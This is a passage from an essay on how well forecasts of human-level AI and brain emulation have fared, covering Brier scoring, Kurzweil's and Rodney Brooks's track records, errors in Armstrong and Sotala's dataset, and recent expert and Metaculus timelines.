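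Muehlhauser noticed the same mistake in computer scientists he talked to. They would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then confidently say that a particular difficult technology was more than fifty years away. He considers these statements contradictory, but whether they are depends on how confidently the second one is made. Suppose a scientist has so little idea when human-level AI will arrive that she gives a 25 percent chance to each of four periods: 1 to 10 years from now, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. If she spreads the probability within each period evenly on a logarithmic scale, she should give about a 58 percent chance to a wait of more than fifty years. If she rules out waits of over 1,000 years and gives each remaining period a third, the figure falls to about 43 percent. Having so little idea when AI will arrive is therefore consistent with saying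 it is probably more than fifty years away, but not with being sure of it.

Readers objected that Muehlhauser had chosen his examples selectively. One noted that five years before the first Moon landing, it looked a few years off. Another said there were still no economical flying cars. A third asked how he could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic forecasts that came true. Muehlhauser conceded the point and withdrew the accusation, because he did not know how the scientists' other predictions had turned out. His examples show that experts can be badly wrong when they predict that something won't happen soon, but not how often this happens.

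Confident pessimism is sometimes justified. Another reader gave the examples of perpetual motion, which physical law rules out, and practical travel near the speed of light, where engineers know how much energy it needs and how far short every available engine falls. Critics of the singularity have no comparable calculation for human-level AI. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told The New Yorker he thought AI was very far away if intelligence is a collection of a million separate tricks that evolution discovered. If it consists of something like twenty-three general mechanisms that work together, he thought AI could be much closer. Twenty-five years earlier he had felt that there were gaping holes in what researchers knew, but he no longer did.

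### Poggio's twenty years

Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision in brains and machines at MIT, made one of the best-known failed forecasts in this debate. In an October 2014 interview, he said that describing what a picture shows would be one of the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine. He thought it would require another cycle of basic research, and, according to The New Yorker, he expected that to take at least twenty years.

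On 17 November 2014, Google researchers announced a program that could write captions for photographs. *A picture is worth a thousand (coherent) words* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) showed captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top oven". The researchers borrowed the idea from machine translation, in which one neural network turns a French sentence into a list of numbers and another turns the numbers into a German sentence. They replaced the first network with one that recognises objects in photographs. The second network then wrote a caption one word at a time, choosing each word based on the picture and the words so far. The researchers trained the two networks together on photographs that people had already described.

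Google's program captioned pictures well, but not as well as people. *Show and Tell* (2014), the researchers' technical paper, rated the captions using BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of words in a caption that also appear in people's captions of the same picture. On one standard set of photographs, the previous best program scored 25, Google's scored 59 and people scored about 69, so Google's program closed about three-quarters of the gap between the previous best and people. But BLEU-1 counts single words, so a caption can score well by naming the right objects even if it gets the relationship between them wrong. The researchers claimed only to have "gotten a bit closer" to what people do.

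If Poggio meant descriptions as good as a person's, one could therefore argue that Google had not yet refuted him. But AI had largely reached that standard by halfway through his twenty years. *CapArena* (2025) found that leading AI models had matched or surpassed people at writing detailed descriptions of images, partly because even expert annotators sometimes overlook details. Researchers did much basic work in the meantime, so Poggio may have been right that the task needed more research but wrong about how long that research would take.

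When a reporter asked him about Google's program, Poggio said that it automatically associated objects with words, without understanding what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he had been wrong, and asked, "How do you decide?" He needed to settle that before making the forecast. He had originally spoken of describing an image, which people can test, but he defended the forecast by saying the program didn't understand the image, and he offered no test for understanding.

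His broader claims have held up better. The same month, he told *Science* that machines were a long way from seeing as well as people. *Helping robots see the big picture* (Bohannon, 2014) reports his comparison between a child, who can recognise a new object after seeing a couple of examples, and a program, which needed to train on millions of images. In a 2015 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Poggio described AI's recent successes as engineering and said that scientists were still very far from understanding how people answer questions about images. Programs that answer such questions do not contradict him, because his claim was about how people do it.

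A later account also exaggerates Poggio's prediction. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book in The American Scholar, Sam Kean says Google's program did exactly what Poggio had "deemed impossible". Poggio had said it would take at least twenty years, which is a much weaker claim and a less embarrassing mistake. People who collect failed predictions can exaggerate their opponents' positions, just as critics of the singularity do.

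### Who owes a forecast

The critics' best defence is that the burden of proof lies with whoever names a date. Kurzweil says 2045, so he has to give good reasons for it. A critic only needs to find a gap in his argument, not offer a date of her own. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni took roughly this position in 2015, when he told The New Yorker that he might be wrong about how distant AI was, but that as a scientist he wanted to see the evidence.

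Novella's refusal to guess a date for an artificial brain fits this defence well. He said that nobody knew how complex the problem was, and a forecaster who knows that little should spread her probability over many decades. Any single date would make her look more certain than she is, so declining to give one can be a sign of good calibration. There is also evidence that such dates are worth little. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that experts' dates for AI contradicted one another considerably and looked no different from those of non-experts.

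This defence does not cover critics who make forecasts of their own. "Centuries away" and Allen and Greaves's prediction about the end of the century are forecasts, just as "2045" is. It also does not cover anyone who says the date is unknowable and then tells people not to worry.

Assigning the burden of proof can settle who has won an argument, but it doesn't provide the estimate Hanson asked Linden for. People who want to prepare for brain emulation need to know how likely it is and when it might happen. If experts decline to say, people who know less will supply the numbers or act as though the chance were zero. David McAllester, who headed a panel on the long-term future of AI at a meeting of researchers in Asilomar, California, was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 percent certain that people were safe from an intelligence explosion for fifty years, and said it felt like hubris.

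Experts can answer Hanson with probabilities, without claiming to know the date. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a 25 percent chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it never would, which leaves 65 percent for all the years after 2030. Novella had given a partial answer in 2008, when he called it highly likely that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain this century.

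Such ranges are often too narrow. Muehlhauser cites research in which people gave ranges they were 80 percent sure contained the right answer, but the ranges contained it only 30 to 40 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for the low and high ends separately, so that people had to think of reasons for each, the figure rose to nearly 60 percent. A neuroscientist answering Hanson could do the same, first considering how emulation might arrive surprisingly early and then what might delay it for centuries.

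## How the forecasts of both sides have been scored

Kurzweil's forecasts about brain science have mostly failed or are about to, and the critics who doubted them have been right so far. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because most of their dates have not arrived. Researchers have graded many older AI forecasts, and one well-known sceptic grades his own every year. Some of these gradings contain errors.

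### The Brier score

A forecast that states a probability can be scored afterwards with the Brier score, the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. A proponent who gives 90 percent to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.9² = 0.81, and a critic who gives 2 percent to an event that does happen scores 0.98², or about 0.96. Either would have scored 0.25 with a forecast of 50 percent.

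Squaring the gap makes confident mistakes expensive. It also means that a forecaster does best on average by stating the chance she really believes in. If the true chance is *p* and she states *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first part is luck, which she can't change, but the second part disappears if she states the true chance. For an event with a 30 percent chance of happening, the scores are:

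| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.96 | Almost 0 | 0.29 |
| 30 percent | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Hardly anyone in the dispute over brain science stated a probability, so a grader can usually only count how many forecasts came true. That count ignores how difficult the forecasts were. Someone who predicted every January from 1950 to 2000 that human-level AI would not arrive that year would have been right every time without knowing when it would arrive.

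Long-range forecasts in general are hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and could learn little from it. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, the facts needed to check others were hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. In most cases he also had no baseline to compare them with, such as a simple rule anyone could have followed.

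### Brain forecasts that are due or nearly due

Kurzweil predicted dates for advances in brain science many times, and the dates were not always the same. According to the summary of his 2005 talk *The accelerating power of technology*, by the 2020s people would have reverse-engineered the brain and nanobots would be operating their consciousness. In WNYC Studios' *The future brain*, he says "we'll have finished the reverse engineering of the human brain" by 2029. In January 2013 an interviewer asked him when the average person would have a brain connected to computers. He answered the 2030s and described devices the size of blood cells that would link the brain to the cloud (Fortune, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, 2013).

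His date for nanobots in people's heads had therefore moved by about a decade in eight years. The comparison is a little unfair, because a technology can exist for years before the average person has it. But he had also expected nanobots to scan living brains during the 2020s, and nobody has built one that can.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Markram, 2009: a simulated human brain | About 2019 | Wrong |
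| Koch, 2012: no full simulation of the brain within a decade | 2022 | Right |
| Kurzweil, 2005: effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005: nanobots scan living brains from inside | End of 2029 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Linden, 2011: nanobots will not explore the brain in the 2020s | End of 2029 | Almost certainly right |
| Linden, 2011: useful uploading by the 2020s is too optimistic | End of 2029 | Almost certainly right |

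The sceptics score better in all six rows, but the rows are far from independent tests, because they all depend on whether brain science would speed up dramatically in the 2010s and 2020s, which it didn't. Linden's reason for doubting the nanobots also remains untested, because engineers have not got far enough to find out whether a nanobot could move through brain tissue.

Most of the other forecasts cannot be graded yet.

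| Forecast | When it can be graded |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | End of 2029 at the latest |
| Kurzweil: uploading succeeds by the end of the 2030s | End of 2039 at the latest |
| Linden: useful uploading by the 2030s is too optimistic | End of 2039, or earlier if he is wrong |
| Kurzweil: the singularity in 2045 | 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: human emulations before mid-century, if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons is enough | About 2050 |
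| Novella: scientists will very probably reverse-engineer the brain this century | 2100, or earlier if he is right |
| Allen and Greaves: people will still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity is near | 2100, or earlier if they are wrong |
| Nicolelis: no engineering will ever reproduce the brain | Only if he is wrong |

Forecasts of emulation may be easier to grade than forecasts of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind", which means a lot of work of a known kind, from insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take but much worse at predicting insight. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. Armstrong and Sotala thought the emulation forecasts were among the few to make a convincing case that only grind was needed, and they liked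 that such forecasts can be tested along the way. Mapping a connectome looks like grind, but inferring a neuron's behaviour from its shape may take insight.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The largest early study of AI forecasts began with 257 predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. Two experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so at least some experts had to be badly wrong.

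Armstrong and Sotala compared expert predictions with non-expert ones and concluded that the dates looked no different. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert.

This result came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

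Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did, separating researchers who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers.

| Group | Put AI 10 to 25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54 percent | 8 percent |
| Other AI researchers | 27 percent | 23 percent |
| Futurists | 47 percent | 20 percent |
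| Everyone else | 13 percent | 50 percent |

The groups differ, although each is small. The table can't show which group is best informed. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may be a cause of their career choice as well as a result of what they learned.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed looked much like the full set, and concluded that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012, the ten-year and twenty-year forecasts from 1990 and the ten-year forecasts from 2000 have failed. Two-thirds of these failures are ten-year forecasts and none are thirty-year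 forecasts, even though people forecast the same way each time. So if the failures resemble the full set, people must have changed how they forecast.

AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI about equally far into the future. This gives Armstrong and Sotala some support, because one might expect the predicted wait to shrink if forecasters had been responding to progress. But a constant wait can also be reasonable. If an event has the same 20 percent chance of happening every year, the date by which it has an even chance of having happened is always about three years away.

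The collection is also a biased sample of opinion. Muehlhauser (2016) sorted a cleaned-up version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares public statements with anonymous surveys of similar people, and the surveys give dates roughly a decade later. People who expect an early date are evidently more likely to announce it, so a field judged by its famous forecasters will seem more optimistic than it is.

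### The Maes–Garreau law

In its strict form, the Maes–Garreau law says that people expect an exciting technology to arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. The two years reportedly matched for every forecaster. Kelly says nobody kept the data.

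Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 forecasts of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts instead measured the correlation between forecasters' ages and their predicted waits, using its own version of the data. If people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, the young should expect a much longer wait than the old, and the correlation should be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero.

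This is good evidence that fear of death does not determine when people expect human-level AI, but weaker evidence about uploading and the singularity. AI Impacts points out that those events might save a person from dying, which human-level AI would not do directly, so wishful thinking could affect forecasts of them more. Kurzweil's dates don't fit the pattern that Maes reported. He was born in 1948 and turned seventy about two decades before his date for uploading, although someone who expects medicine to keep him alive may not think of seventy as the end of his life.

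### Early AI forecasts and their critics

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI, looked up the original sources, and found only mixed support for the common belief that researchers have always promised human-level machines within twenty years. Optimism peaked from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", programs that did one narrow job and made money.

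Some early forecasts deserve their bad reputation. I. J. Good, whose definition of an ultraintelligent machine started the discussion, guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had changed his date for such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Other famous examples are misleading. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he said people would keep their economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that require dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and researchers who had spent time with the reporter said the reporter had invented other quotations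 too. Minsky later said his real view at the time was closer to a remark by his colleague John McCarthy, who had put the wait at between four and four hundred years, a range that is likely to be right but too wide to be much help in planning.

Surveys again show more cautious forecasts than quotations do. In 1972 Donald Michie asked more than sixty British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within twenty years, 32 percent said between twenty and fifty, and 42 percent said more than fifty. The last group was right, since computers had not reached that level by 2022.

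The early optimists also made Kurzweil's mistake about the brain. According to one of the histories Muehlhauser used, the first AI researchers did worry about how to make a machine think like a person when nobody knew how people think. But most of them considered the problem minor and expected to solve it within a few years.

Critics had a mixed record too. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this unconvincing because if brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem, machines should be able to as well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Many AI researchers ignored or misrepresented him, but Muehlhauser concluded that he had been largely right, and for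 roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s, so readers who took him literally would have drawn a much stronger conclusion than his arguments supported.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made one of the best early forecasts about copying the brain. In 1963 he wrote that simulating the brain's neurons had a long-range future, but that he did not expect spectacular results for a decade or two unless neurophysiologists made a real breakthrough, and he was right. He also warned that people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, which is Kurzweil's complaint about his critics. A person can evidently believe in exponential progress and still expect brain simulation to be slow.

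### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil is unusual in having published enough dated predictions to grade. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the 2009 chapter into 172 predictions, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". A second group rated them separately. Years later, Armstrong asked 34 volunteers to rate 105 predictions about 2019 in the same way. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

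| Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| For 2009, nine volunteers | 42 percent | 46 percent |
| For 2009, second group | 30 percent | 57 percent |
| For 2019 | 24 percent | 67 percent |

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of 147 as correct, or 86 percent. He stated no probabilities, but a hypothetical example shows how overconfidence can worsen a forecaster's score. If he had been 86 percent sure of each prediction beforehand and 42 percent had come true, his Brier score would have been about 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving each one a 50 percent chance.

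A forecast about the details of future technology can be wrong in many ways, so a random one would almost always fail. The percentages therefore don't mean that Kurzweil's predictions were worse than guessing. Armstrong still considered him an acceptable forecaster, but very poor at assessing himself.

These totals count easy and difficult predictions equally. For 2009, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so a single mistaken idea about roads scored 50 percent. For 2019, the prediction that the volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist. They unanimously rated five others false, all about virtual reality, including three-dimensional phone calls in which the caller seems physically present.

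More volunteers answered "cannot decide" on one of Kurzweil's predictions about the brain than on any other prediction. He wrote that by 2019 it would be "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Anatomists had known for centuries that the brain has different regions, so it was unclear what he was predicting.

In *Futurist predictions*, Luu found two habits common among futurists with poor records. They relied on one big idea, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, and did badly even if the idea was correct. They also failed to examine their past errors seriously, and used a few successes to sell their next predictions. Kurzweil reviews his predictions, which most forecasters don't do. But he judged 86 percent of them correct, while outsiders found 30 to 42 percent correct, so his review can't have taught him much about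 his mistakes.

### A sceptic who grades himself

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, published a long list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. They cover self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. Each has a "no earlier than" date, a "by" date or the label "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He wrote many of them in response to predictions he thought far too optimistic.

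In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his list had "held up pretty well" and that he had been a little too optimistic. In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions before their dates, which left 19 open. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, and they made up less than 8.5 percent in 2025. He had also predicted that fifty of the hundred largest American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

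Brooks has done well, but his favourite kind of prediction, that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, can't show that he expected it too soon. If he says no earlier than 2028 and it happens in 2060, he was right. He gave that date for a robot able to help elderly people wash and get out of bed. He now thinks such a robot is much further away, and he still counts the prediction as a success. Only his "by" dates can show that he expected something too soon. He missed one when he predicted that private companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026.

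Brooks also decides what counts as fulfilling a prediction. Waymo's cars appear to drive themselves, but employees can send them instructions when the software can't interpret a situation, and gig workers come to close doors that passengers leave open. Brooks thinks the companies had promised something else, and when a technology arrives in a different form than people expected, he wants credit for having said it would take longer. He may be right about the cars, but a forecaster who settles such questions after the event can usually find a reading in his own favour, as Kurzweil did. For the fifty-city prediction, however, Brooks accepted taxis with remote human help, which made his forecast easier to refute.

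In predictions that are still open, Brooks expects no AI with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He doesn't expect to live to see a robot that understands its own existence as a six-year-old does. If Kurzweil is right about 2029, these dates will probably look far too late, though a computer could pass a written conversation test without reaching any of the milestones. Brooks also predicts that by 2036 researchers will have promising alternatives to the simple artificial neurons used in today's AI, but that none will be clearly the best. He therefore expects better ideas from neuroscience, or at least ideas that look more like real neurons, to take at least another decade to produce results.

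Brooks also left some guesses off the list. He nearly predicted when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided against it because he had no expertise in the subject. That was sensible, and the prediction would have been badly wrong. But his record therefore measures how well he forecasts in fields he chose because he knew them.

### How the experts of 2016 have done

A survey can avoid several of these problems because everyone answers the same questions and gives probabilities. In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers about human-level AI and 32 narrower tasks. Their median date for human-level AI was 2056. Levermore (2023) checked the narrower tasks in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. AI could write good Python code and transcribe speech as well as a person, but could not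 fold laundry as well as one. The researchers had also given even odds that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds within four years, but it had not.

Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore also calculated what they would have scored with different dates.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
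| Every wait 1.5 times longer | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace, and they had some idea of which tasks would come first. However, someone who had given every task the same 31 percent chance, the share that came true, would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in advance, and Levermore's rounding of the forecasts probably made the researchers look somewhat worse than they were. But the two scores are too close to show that the researchers had much skill at telling the tasks apart.

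The same survey shows that long-range dates depend on how the question is asked. When AI Impacts asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance, the median answer was forty years away, but when it asked for the probability of human-level AI in forty years, the median answer was 30 percent. Researchers with a settled opinion would have given consistent answers to the two questions.

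### Current forecasts

Some forecast dates for human-level AI have moved much earlier in recent years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the forecasts of Kokotajlo, who argued that the brain's complexity is little evidence of how hard AI is to build. In 2018 his forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070. His median was about 2050 by early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, and 2027 by December 2022. The definitions varied, and he may have had good reasons for each change. But unless his stated range was always very wide, moving his median by four decades in about four years means he was either far too confident before or is too confident now.

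Larger groups of forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts gave a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, is 2047. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

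The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is the best evidence so far of an error on the sceptical side, because it compares numerical forecasts with results. But it covers only benchmarks over a short period. Levermore cautions that accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to distant ones, and a system can exceed expectations on tests long before it outperforms professionals in every office job.

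On the forecasting website Metaculus, by contrast, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" became later between 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 it stood at August 2028. The date for the "first general AI system", a more demanding standard, was October 2032. A later date can mean that forecasters have become more pessimistic, or simply that another year has passed without the event.

Platforms like Metaculus should eventually make both sides easier to score, because they collect probabilities for precisely worded questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reports that 69 of 111 questions from the tournament had been settled by June 2023. The dispute about the brain has produced only a handful of settled forecasts, too few to measure anyone's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 90 percent has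 about a 7 percent chance of getting three or more wrong.
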